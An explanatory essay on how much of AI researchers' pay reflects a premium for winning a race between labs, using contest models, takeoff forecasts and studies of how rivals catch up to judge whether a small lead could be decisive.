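# The race premium in AI researchers' pay: what labs pay for a decisive lead, and how to tell it from research productivity

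## What is a race premium on a researcher's pay?

A race premium is the part of an AI researcher's pay that exists only because being ahead of rivals is worth something beyond the progress itself. AI companies compete for the few people who know how to train the most capable models, and since 2025 some reported offers have resembled professional athletes' contracts. Some of that money pays for research and some may pay for a position in the race, but the size of an offer doesn't show how much goes to each.

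In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found a startup. Meta offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years to join its work on superintelligence (AI that exceeds the human mind), according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). Deitke declined because he preferred to stay with the startup. Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Meta doubled the offer to as much as $250 million, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*. Deitke accepted this offer, which Asianet Newsable reports could pay him up to $100 million in the first year.

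Deitke might add an enormous amount of progress to any lab that employs him, or he might add a modest amount that was worth a fortune to Meta. Meta's situation at the time fits the idea of a desperate buyer well enough. *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* (Kopytoff, 2025) described an AI effort with a reputation for lagging the competition and tens of billions of dollars in future profits at risk. That doesn't rule out an exceptional researcher. Meta doubled its offer after Deitke met Zuckerberg, but the meeting didn't make him better at research. The higher offer shows only that the first was well below what Meta was willing to pay.

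Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Claude's developer, Anthropic, thinks efficiency gains alone easily justify such sums. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he called $100 million over four years "actually pretty cheap" because running Anthropic's models 1% or 5% more efficiently is worth so much to the business. If a hypothetical company spent $10 billion a year serving its models to customers, a 1% saving would be worth $100 million a year, enough to cover the whole four-year package in one year.

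Mann's example doesn't involve a race, though, since the saving would be worth about as much if Anthropic had no competitors. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that buyers bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. On that account, ability only makes a researcher eligible for the premium. The premium itself is for holding a position at the current tightest bottleneck, and the market would reprice it if the race ended or the bottleneck moved. A researcher's denial value is the value to a lab of that researcher not working for a rival.

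### Two factors

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models that are among the best in existence. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in 2025 Meta was spending heavily to rejoin them. A lab's main inputs are researchers and compute, which is the computing power it uses to run experiments, train models and serve customers. A researcher's marginal product is the extra research progress the lab gets from one more researcher, with its other resources held fixed. We can measure this progress in days, where one day of progress is what the whole lab gets done in a day at its present pace.

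The most a lab will pay for someone is then a product of two things:

*maximum pay = value of a unit of progress × progress the researcher adds*

This is ordinary economics of the firm. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it out for AI research. A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost buys each input *i* up to the point where

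*pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the input's price, *∂R/∂Xᵢ* is its marginal product, and *μ* is a multiplier, common to all inputs, equal to the lab's cost of one more unit of research. If the lab can also choose how much research to do, it buys inputs until that cost equals the value of the extra unit, so *μ* is also the value of a unit of research to the lab. The lab pays for researchers and chips at the same rate per unit of research they add at the margin.

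A race works on the value of the unit. Write *v* for what a day of progress would be worth if rivals' positions made no difference, and *r* for what it is worth on top of that because it puts the lab a day further ahead, or a day less far behind. With *m* for the progress the researcher adds, the ceiling on pay is (*v* + *r*) × *m*, and the race accounts for *r* × *m* of it. Research productivity, meaning how much progress given researchers and given compute produce, works on *m* instead. Better methods, tools or skills raise it. (So can a purchase of more chips per researcher, which raises *m* without anybody having become more skilled.)

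Some invented figures show the difficulty:

| Case | Value of a day of progress | Progress the researcher adds in a year | Most the lab will pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | $2 million | 1 day | $2 million |
| A race makes each day worth $3 million more | $5 million | 1 day | $5 million |
| No race, but better methods and tools | $2 million | 2.5 days | $5 million |

Pay has risen by a factor of two and a half in both of the lower rows. The lab gets two and a half days of progress for its money if better tools caused the rise, but still gets one day if the race did. An outsider who sees only the $5 million cannot tell whether the race or better tools caused the rise.

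The formula gives a ceiling on pay, and actual pay can fall well below it. A lab with no competition for its staff could value its lead very highly and pay nothing extra for it. *v* and *r* are also harder to separate than the algebra suggests. A better model sells more partly because it is good and partly because the rival's is worse, and the second part counts as *r* even when nobody involved believes in a decisive race. Mann's efficiency saving is almost entirely *v*, but most other kinds of progress are a mixture of the two.

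### Where the extra value comes from

The size of *r* depends on how much a lead is worth. A lab's frontier lead is the number of months by which its best AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. In an ordinary market, a three-month lead earns roughly three months of better sales, which doesn't justify a nine-figure contract. The same lead can be worth much more in a winner-take-all contest, where whoever finishes first gets nearly the whole reward, however narrow the margin. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) uses the example of the 100 metres at the London Olympics. Usain Bolt won by 0.12 seconds, and most people cannot name the runner-up.

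The prospect of a takeoff gives AI companies a particular reason to suspect that their own contest might be like this. In a takeoff, AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before, and a lab that enters slightly ahead might come out very far ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which Whitfill and Wu (2025) quote in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* as typical of industry thinking. The Epoch AI essay is less definite about what the labs are racing toward, but it assumes that the prize involves automating large amounts of human labour, potentially worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. A lab could justify a great deal of pay for even a slight improvement in its odds of winning a prize that large.

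A lab that expects a takeoff will bid just as high for researchers whether or not it is right. A race premium, if there is one, is therefore evidence about what executives believe and only indirectly about what AI will do.

### The star and the marginal researcher

Nearly all the reported figures are for stars, which makes it hard to identify a race premium. Epoch AI's rough pay scale runs from about $50,000 a year for postdocs, through million-dollar pay for most researchers at frontier labs, to more than $30 million for stars. The obvious explanation is that stars are far better researchers. They might be excellent at choosing experiments, or at managing training runs that make many ambitious changes at once.

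The essay treats this as very incomplete and relies instead on what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. This effect requires that one person's work reach a very large market and that several less able people can't replace one better person. Small differences in ability then produce large differences in pay, with or without a race. AI labs seem to meet both conditions. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's nearly one billion users, and compute is too limited for anyone to make up for poor judgement by running every experiment. If a lab has room for ten large experiments at a time, a star might get insights from three and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two.

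A star's contract also pays for knowledge of the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run and, in many cases, for managing a team. Some people doubt that stars are worth the money at all. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that strong institutions are a much better use of money than bets on single individuals, citing examples such as the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves. It concludes that the big firms' spending is misguided if its aim is to accelerate scientific progress. But the same spending might be rational for a firm that aims to be two months ahead of a particular competitor.

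The marginal researcher, whom a lab could just as well hire or not hire at the going pay, is a cleaner case. Because the lab is indifferent, it must be paying roughly what that person is worth to it, so the pay roughly equals the ceiling. For Deitke, by contrast, the ceiling was some figure above $125 million that perhaps nobody outside Meta knows.

Dividing a lab's yearly progress by its headcount overstates what one more hire would add, often by a lot. Epoch AI mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that treats research as apple-picking. In the model, researchers search for ideas independently, and extra effort finds new ones at a rate proportional to how many are left, so the value of another equally good researcher falls exponentially as the team grows. As an illustration, if the team already finds 95% of the ideas within reach, one more researcher adds about 16% of what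 the average member does. The true drop is probably gentler because real researchers coordinate and think differently from one another, but it seems hard to dispute that one more researcher adds less than the average member.

A premium on speed should reach these people too, because a day of lead is worth the same whoever supplies it. With the table's figures, the ceiling rises by a factor of 2.5 in both cases, from $2 million to $5 million for someone who adds a day a year and from $200,000 to $500,000 for someone who adds a tenth of a day. A rise limited to a few famous researchers would look more like the superstar effect or a bidding war over secrets. In China, at least, the rise seems to be broad. A researcher at a large company told 华尔街见闻 (*从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*) that the yearly pay an ordinary algorithm researcher will accept had gone from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million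 in a single year. A race premium would produce a broad rise like this, but so would a boom in revenue or compute.

### What people infer from pay

The race premium matters to more than recruiters and shareholders because researchers' pay is used as evidence in one of the main disputes about AI's future, whether people or compute limit AI research. AI systems that can do researchers' work might speed up progress enormously if people are the limit, but would mostly have to wait for the same chips as human researchers if compute is.

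Investors make this inference quickly. Sequoia Capital, in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, calls talent "the new bottleneck in AI" and immediately turns to pay packages that resemble those of professional athletes. Economists are more careful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that roughly 70% of research and development spending goes on labour, and takes this to suggest that 1% more cognitive labour yields 0.7% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive the rule behind such estimates: when a firm minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles the output, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%.

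Whitfill and Wu use wages more directly. They use 27 observations from four labs to estimate how the labs changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If raw compute is what matters, labs can easily substitute people and compute for each other, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58 (anything above 1 means ready substitution). But the estimate is about zero if what matters is the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest models, and more people are then of little use without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu also assume that salary is always 40% of total compensation. That may have been tolerable up to 2024, but it would miss a premium paid mainly in stock.

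A race makes each unit of research progress worth more to a lab. This raises the value of researchers and compute by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. That no longer holds if part of a salary pays for something other than research at that lab, such as keeping the researcher away from a rival.

The level of pay and the gaps in pay between researchers have no such protection. Epoch AI points out that if a hundredfold gap in pay reflected a hundredfold gap in quality, an AI that simulated a top researcher might speed up progress far more than one that simulated an average researcher. If the superstar effect produces most of the pay gap, the difference between the two AIs could be quite small. Epoch AI adds that most people who expect an intelligence explosion probably don't rely much on this argument.

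A researcher's pay also affects whether their work counts as automatable. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, "at an equal cost". Suppose an AI system can do one researcher's work for $3 million of compute a year. By this definition, the work is not automatable while the researcher is paid $2 million, but it becomes automatable once a race pushes that pay to $5 million, even though neither the AI nor the researcher has improved.

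## How much more is a small lead worth when it decides the race?

To a lab in a race, an extra month of lead is worth the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the prize, which is how much more money the winner makes than the losers. If the month raises a lab's chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by two percentage points, it is worth $20 billion. Nobody knows how steeply the chance of winning climbs as a lead grows, but a simple model shows how much the value of a month depends on it.

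### The value of a month

Economists often describe contests with a logistic curve. If a lab is *L* months ahead of its only rival, its chance of winning is

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−κL))*

Here *e* is about 2.718, *L* is negative for a lab that is behind, and κ (kappa), the contest sensitivity, measures how strongly each month of lead raises the lab's odds. *p* is one half if the race is level or if κ is zero, in which case a lead makes no difference. Each further month of lead multiplies the odds by *e^κ*. If κ is 0.075 per month, each month multiplies the odds by 1.08, and a lab with a year's lead wins 71% of the time. If κ is 0.30, each month multiplies them by 1.35, and the same lead wins 97% of the time.

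Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed this curve as an alternative to the usual one, in which the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts. Under the ratio version, a side that makes no effort loses everything, however little the other side does. Hirshleifer had battles in mind, where the loser often keeps something and an army gains most by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. The curve suits AI labs because a lead is already a difference between two dates. It also implies that if both labs get a month faster, neither lab's odds change, so the extra value the race gives a month comes entirely from lowering the rival's chances.

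Differentiating the curve gives the value of a month. While the rival's speed stays the same, *p* rises at a rate of κ*p*(1 − *p*) per month of extra lead, so

*value of a month saved = κ × p × (1 − p) × prize*

If a level race has a prize of $1 trillion and κ is 0.075, a month is worth 0.075 × ¼ × $1 trillion, or $18.75 billion. A researcher who saves the lab a hundredth of a month, about seven hours, is worth $187.5 million. If κ is 0.30 instead, the same researcher is worth $750 million.

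Large salaries are very easy to justify this way. On the first set of assumptions, Meta's $250 million offer to Matt Deitke would have broken even if he saved the company about ten hours in total. That figure is so low mainly because the trillion-dollar prize, which is invented, is so large. With a prize a tenth as large, he would have had to save about 100 hours. The fourfold increase from $187.5 million to $750 million, however, comes entirely from changing the assumed effect of a lead, so it would still be fourfold with a different prize.

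### Why a more decisive race can make a month worth less

It would be natural to conclude that the more decisive the race, the more a lab should pay to speed up. That is true only while the race is close. The table keeps the $1 trillion prize and shows what a month is worth at different leads (again, the figures are illustrative):

| Lead | κ = 0.075 | κ = 0.30 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18.8 billion | $75 billion | $250 billion |
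| 3 months | $18.5 billion | $62 billion | $45 billion |
| 6 months | $17.8 billion | $37 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 months | $15.4 billion | $7.8 billion | $6 million |

For a lab with a six-month lead, the value of another month starts at about $18 billion, peaks near $37 billion when κ is about 0.26, and falls to about $2.5 billion at κ = 1. In a level race at κ = 1, a month is worth about $250 billion. The month is worth so much less to the leading lab because it already has a 99.75% chance of winning, which another month can raise by at most 0.25 percentage points.

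For any lead *L*, a more decisive race (a higher κ) raises the value of a month until κ*L* reaches about 1.54, where the leader has an 82% chance of winning, and lowers it after that. The value peaks at a κ of about 1.5 for a one-month lead and about 0.13 for a one-year lead.

The formula gives the leader and the lab behind the same value for an extra month, because one lab's gain in probability of winning is the other's loss. Hirshleifer derived this equality and called it "possibly surprising". If two labs are six months apart in a very decisive race for the same prize, neither has much reason to pay for one more month.

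The hump also appears with the ratio version that Hirshleifer wanted to supplement, which Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, and Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, both use. Sahm's two players value the prize differently, and their total effort first rises and then falls as the contest becomes better at rewarding effort. The peak comes earlier when the players are more unequal. When the weaker player values the prize at less than about 28% of what the stronger one does, the algebra is the same as above, and the peak again comes where the favourite has an 82% chance of winning.

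Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a similar pattern in a model of two AI companies whose progress risks a disaster. As the contest gets steeper, the incentive to push on keeps growing if the companies are level. If the rival is stuck at the starting line, the incentive grows at first and then shrinks.

### Giving up

Patent-race theorists already knew in the 1980s that a widening gap can end a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms in a market too small for both to profit if they keep researching until one makes the discovery. If the leader can be sure of staying ahead, even a tiny head start makes the follower quit at once, because the follower knows it will have to quit eventually and would lose money until then. It quits even though discovery is partly luck and it might have won.

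Their last model is closer to a race between labs. Each firm needs a fixed number of steps to reach the patent. In each period it can stand still, take one step, or sprint, which means taking two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's move only afterwards. Level firms sprint, at least when the finish is near enough. A firm one step behind may either sprint or quit, and the leader sometimes sprints too in case it is about to be caught. A firm two steps behind always quits, and the leader then takes one step at a time. A more valuable patent makes level firms start sprinting further from the finish, but it changes neither firm's behavior once the gap is two steps, so the leader spends no more on speed.

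Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, model a race in which progress is uncertain and each competitor responds to the other. Efforts rise as the gap narrows, which fits the logistic formula, but the formula doesn't account for their finding that the leader tries harder than the follower. The formula covers only a single decision, whereas in a contest of many rounds, winning one round also makes later rounds easier to win. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) shows this for a tug-of-war, where the laggard gives up completely once the gap is large enough and the leader then wins easily. So a leader may value a month more than the formula suggests while there is still a chance of making the rival give up.

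Laboratory experiments support this discouragement effect, though not uniformly. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of volunteers run a version of the 1983 race in which each player could also benefit from the other's research. On average, level players put in the most effort and followers the least, with leaders in between. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018) that comes closer to testing an increase in κ. In it, stiffer competition made level firms invest more and laggards invest less.

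Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' model and found less support for the theory. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), discouragement appears only when the head start is large enough, and it is weaker than the theory predicts. Players who had already spent a lot also tended to keep spending, especially if they were behind. That seems relevant to companies that have already spent tens of billions of dollars on AI.

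A competitor that falls behind may also take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired players choose in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50% longer but raised their risk of a setback. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe step more often. This is fairly weak evidence, since the experiment's two planned hypotheses failed and the finding comes from exploratory analysis. The effect of race position is barely statistically significant in the full regression, and it is not significant when the players' first-round choices are left out.

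### What keeps a distant rival in the race

Fudenberg and colleagues argue that whether a follower competes depends on whether it can leapfrog the leader. It might get lucky and finish a whole stage of research before the leader does, or it might catch up unnoticed, because the leader learns of its progress only after a delay. The shorter the delay, the smaller the lead needed to make the follower quit.

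AI labs keep much of their progress secret, so they can't be sure how far apart they are. This uncertainty matters a great deal when κ is high. Suppose κ is 1 and a lab believes it is six months ahead, but sees a 10% chance that its rival has secretly caught up. Averaged over the two possibilities, a month is worth about $27 billion to the lab, compared with $2.5 billion if it were certain of its lead. The higher figure is most of what a month would be worth in a moderately decisive race.

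A big jump can also be worth a lot to a lab that is too far behind to gain much from a small one. Suppose a lab is six months behind, again with κ at 1 and a $1 trillion prize. The first month it makes up is worth only about $4 billion, because the lab would still be almost certain to lose. The last month, which brings it level, is worth about $231 billion. Making up all six is worth nearly half the prize. So the lab might have little use for one researcher who saves a few hours, but be willing to pay a fortune for a team that could plausibly close the whole gap. Each member's contribution is worth far more if the others come too, so it would be a mistake to value them separately. This may be part of why a company in Meta's position in 2025 would bid so aggressively.

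For these reasons, the hump is less useful for predicting pay than it looks in the table. A lab that was clearly and permanently ahead in a decisive race should pay little for extra speed, but it's less obvious that any lab has ever believed it was in that position.

### Gan's race between three labs

The values of κ used so far are arbitrary. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to find one that fits a particular scenario. Three labs go through a takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to research that makes its models more capable, and a larger share lets it finish the takeoff sooner. One lab then wins a commercial prize, with the odds given by a three-way version of the logistic curve. Each lab also has some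 value that it keeps whether or not it wins. A catastrophe at any lab destroys both the prize and this value for everyone.

With Gan's κ of 0.075 per month, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. The prize makes up half of the labs' combined value.

When the labs are level, saving a month gets a lab its money a month sooner, which is worth 0.25% of its stake at Gan's discount rate. It also raises the lab's chance of winning by 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is 5% of its original one-third chance, and since the prize accounts for half of the stake, the stake rises by 2.5%. The month is therefore worth 2.75% of the stake, eleven times its value from discounting alone. If all three labs arrived a month earlier, each would gain only the 0.25%, because their chances of winning would not change.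 The 2.5% gain would also disappear if every lab published its findings immediately, since no lab could then get ahead.

The number of labs makes little difference. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, better odds add 2.25% per month with two labs and 2.4% with four.

None of this measures how decisive the real race is. Gan takes the three companies, the 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the discount rate and the prize's share of the total. Gan then works backwards to κ by supposing that racing labs devote 50% of their compute to capability research and asking how much they must care about the prize to do something so dangerous. This calculation determines only the product of κ and the prize's share, so if the prize were a quarter of the total instead of half, κ would have to be twice as large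 to produce the same behaviour.

The multiple of eleven depends heavily on the assumed danger. Gan also fits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, a month saved is then worth only about 2.3 times its value from discounting alone, and κ is about 0.01. Below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because the labs would race harder than Gan assumes even if speed didn't improve their odds of winning. Fast development is therefore evidence of a strong contest only if the labs themselves believe the risk of catastrophe is high, since executives who think the danger is small would race just as hard for a much smaller prize.

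Gan also leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers along the way. This makes a month look worth very little when there is no race, which inflates the multiple. For example, if arriving a month earlier brought in ordinary sales worth another 2.5% of the stake, the race would slightly less than double the value of a month.

### Why the multiple of eleven is gross

A lab that saves a month also arrives with a month's less safety research, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out its stake. In Gan's equilibrium, each lab has already moved compute into research until the added risk from saving another month would fully offset the gain. The lab gains 2.75% of its stake by arriving a month sooner and loses the same amount from the added risk, so its net gain is zero.

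The danger also shrinks the stake. Suppose again that the prize is $1 trillion. A level lab's stake is then about $667 billion if the takeoff goes well. The 75% chance of catastrophe and 18 months of discounting reduce this to about $159 billion at the start. Saving a month is worth $4.4 billion before accounting for the added risk, so the seven hours that the researcher saves are worth $44 million. That is less than a quarter of the $187.5 million in the two-lab illustration, although κ is the same.

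Gan's model doesn't include researchers or wages, but we can work out what a lab in it would pay for a researcher who makes all its research slightly more productive. In Gan's equations, that researcher has the same effect as slightly more research compute. More research compute is worth nothing to the lab at the margin, because the added risk cancels the gain, so the lab would pay nothing for the researcher.

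That conclusion would be absurd for real labs. It follows because compute that serves customers earns nothing in Gan's model. A real lab that hired the researcher could move some compute from research to paying customers and still go as fast as before. The researcher would then be worth whatever customers paid for that compute, even if the lab didn't want to go any faster.

### What else could buy the same month

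A lab should not pay a researcher more for getting it there a month sooner than the cheapest alternative would cost. One alternative is to move compute from customers to research. Gan's model roughly estimates that moving one percentage point of a lab's compute for the whole takeoff makes it arrive about 0.11 months sooner, so saving seven hours would take only about 0.09 points.

Suppose, for illustration, that customers would pay $75 billion for all of the lab's compute over those 18 months. Moving 0.09 percentage points of that compute away from customers would cost the lab about $67 million in lost sales. Under the two-lab formula, the researcher's seven hours are worth $187.5 million, but the lab shouldn't pay more than $67 million if it can get the same seven hours from its own chips for that amount. If the race then becomes more decisive and κ rises to 0.30, the formula's figure rises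 to $750 million, but the most the lab should pay doesn't immediately change, because using its own chips still costs $67 million.

This ceiling can move, however. At $67 million for seven hours, a month costs about $6.7 billion, well below the $18.75 billion the lab values it at. The lab should therefore keep moving compute into research, which makes each further month more expensive. By Gan's formula, a percentage point of compute saves only about half as much time when research already uses 95% of the total. The lab would presumably also give up its least profitable customers first, so each further cut would lose it more profit.

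A lab stops moving compute from customers to research when gaining another month this way would cost as much as the month is worth, or when it has no compute left to move. In Gan's model, labs reach the second point if κ doubles, with 95% of their compute in research and the other 5% reserved for safety. A lab in that position can't gain more time by taking compute from its customers, and the most it would pay a researcher could rise a lot.

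Buying more chips is another alternative, but their supply grows little in the short run when the price rises. One lab can probably buy its way ahead at roughly the going price, but if every lab tries at once, they mostly drive up the price of chips, which raises the ceiling on researchers' pay. A lab might also hire several less famous people for the price of one star, or buy a startup that has already solved the problem.

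How well each of these alternatives holds pay down depends on whether it can replace the researcher. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, described earlier, have opposite implications for compute. If labs can readily substitute compute for people, as the first estimate suggests, a lab facing a very high salary demand can spend the money on experiments instead. If labs need the two in nearly fixed proportions, as the second suggests, extra chips without extra people achieve very little, so the price of chips barely limits what a lab would pay for a researcher.

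## Do AI companies have reason to expect that a small lead will be decisive?

AI companies have good reason to fear falling far behind their rivals, but the case that a lead of a few weeks or months will decide the race is weaker. It depends mainly on whether AI will soon do most AI research, and whether the first lab to reach that point can turn a brief advantage into a lasting one. But labs' offers to researchers depend on what their executives expect, and most of the public evidence about those expectations comes from one company.

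### How a takeoff would stretch a lead

Suppose two labs make the same discoveries in the same order, three months apart. In ordinary times the follower's AI is as good as the leader's was three months ago, a gap many customers would barely notice. In a takeoff the follower is still three months behind, but the leader gets far more done in those three months.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much AI progress would speed up once AI can fully automate AI research. For example, such AI could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Forethought holds compute constant and estimates how quickly these systems would improve AI software, meaning the algorithms, the training data and everything else apart from compute. On these assumptions,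 it gives about a 60% chance of three or more years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten or more.

The 60% is easier to follow with the middle estimates. Forethought assumes that software produced half of recent AI progress and compute the other half, so three years of progress from software alone means six years of software progress. Its median guess is that automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast, and at that pace six years' worth takes nine months. Progress might then speed up or slow down. Each doubling of software efficiency takes

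*2^(p(1/r − 1))*

times as long as the one before. Here *r* measures the returns to software research, and *p* is a positive number that is smaller when extra researchers working in parallel add less. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought's median for *r* is 1.2, but its range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. In the model *r* also falls as software approaches a limit on how efficient it can get, so every takeoff eventually slows.

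The table below applies these estimates to a three-month lead, under the simplifying assumption that the leader moves at a steady pace during the takeoff and the follower keeps its ordinary pace until it can automate research too. Forethought assumes that effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better software, has grown about tenfold a year.

| Leader's pace | Chance of at least this pace | Follower's gap when its own takeoff starts, in ordinary progress | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
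|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | – | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 3 years of progress in 12 months | about 60% | 9 months | 5.6 times |
| 3 years of progress in 4 months | about 40% | 27 months | about 180 times |
| 10 years of progress in 12 months | about 20% | 30 months | about 320 times |

For comparison, GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent text, came out three years before ChatGPT. If a lab's odds of winning depend on the gap in capability, a one-month lead at the start of the takeoff in the second row counts as much as a three-month lead at the ordinary pace, which is the same as tripling κ.

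However, the lead stays three months long. The follower reaches each point in its takeoff three months after the leader did, including the limits of software. The leader's advantage in capability is enormous for a while and then disappears, unless the leader has used those months to do something that the follower can't undo.

These chances also apply only if a lab really does automate its research fully and lets it run without pauses for safety checks or legal review. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. One of its sources for the initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole. The model also assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce compute, with an elasticity of 1. This lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If the lower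 one is right, a shortage of experiments would hold back even millions of AI researchers, and a three-month lead would stay a fairly ordinary one. (Holding compute constant errs in the other direction, since labs would probably keep buying chips.)

### What would make the advantage last

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the policy research institute RAND, models how a temporary lead could become permanent. The model tracks the gaps between two competing economies in AI quality, AI use, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Better AI can widen the quality gap directly by speeding up the leader's research. Wider use can produce data that improve the AI further, and the leader can spend its extra income on data centres that the follower can't afford. Because data and income can entrench a leader even if AI doesn't improve itself, Sytsma concludes that a takeoff driven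 by self-improving AI is sufficient for lasting dominance but not necessary.

The lead fades if the follower can copy the technology fast enough, or if the leader is slow to turn its extra income into working hardware. But once the feedback passes a critical strength, even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. Sytsma found both outcomes in thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions.

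A much simpler example than Sytsma's model shows why. Suppose feedback adds 5% to the gap each month and copying removes 8%. The gap shrinks by 3% a month and halves in about two years. If a takeoff raises the feedback to 11%, the gap grows by 3% a month and doubles in about two years. The gap's starting size, whether a week or a year, doesn't affect which of these happens.

In Sytsma's simulations, the follower also gains far more by acting while the gap is small, and intervention generally achieves little once a takeoff is under way. A lab that is slightly behind and believes this has a reason to spend heavily now, including on people whose pay would look too high in a less competitive market.

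Much of this may not carry over from economies to companies. Two labs in the same city can hire each other's staff, buy chips from the same suppliers and raise money from the same investors, so a trailing lab should be able to keep up more easily than a trailing country. Investors also don't seem to abandon a lab after a bad quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, yet it had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had raised. The simulations also assume that advanced AI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly, which makes every feedback loop stronger than it might be in practice.

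### How rivals keep up

Recent leads among the top labs have been short. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Epoch AI had reported in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is roughly four months of progress. By 17 November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

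OpenAI can't have copied Anthropic's new model in eight days. It must have had its own well under way, so Anthropic was never really four months ahead. Public scores depend a lot on who released a model last, so a lead that looks sudden may mostly reflect release timing.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. At that rate, a four-month lead would shrink to one or two months after a year. Customers may stay longer than the lead lasts, because businesses that have built Claude's coding tool into their own systems can't easily switch to a better model. A temporary lead can therefore have lasting commercial value, but this ordinary advantage of being early doesn't amount to winning most of the prize.

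Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a lab can stay competitive with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a poorer lab to invent better methods faster than rich labs, which can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers. Copying is easier, because researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct methods from what rivals publish. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

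A lagging lab can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this probably helps the most and guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the compute needed severalfold but less than tenfold. Smaller models trained this way lose some of the stronger model's abilities, and they can do well on familiar benchmarks despite having less general knowledge. Overall, Epoch AI thinks labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't keep up at the frontier.

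That conclusion supports the claim that an advantage in compute can be decisive much more than the claim that a small lead can be. Labs with similar amounts of compute don't have a tenfold gap to close. They may need only to learn what the leader did, and every researcher who changes jobs makes this easier. The leader also learns from its rivals, which limits how much copying helps them catch up.

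A takeoff would make copying less effective, because copying takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's new method immediately might need another three months to train a model with it. If the leader were moving at three times the ordinary pace, it would make nine months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. The leader could also keep its best models to itself, leaving rivals nothing new to distil. Labs already use models internally before releasing them. Willison (2026) noticed in September that AI spending per researcher had accelerated sharply in late July, and guessed that OpenAI's staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI expects internal use to matter more within a few years, and says it could widen the gap between rich and poor labs even if their compute grows at the same rate.

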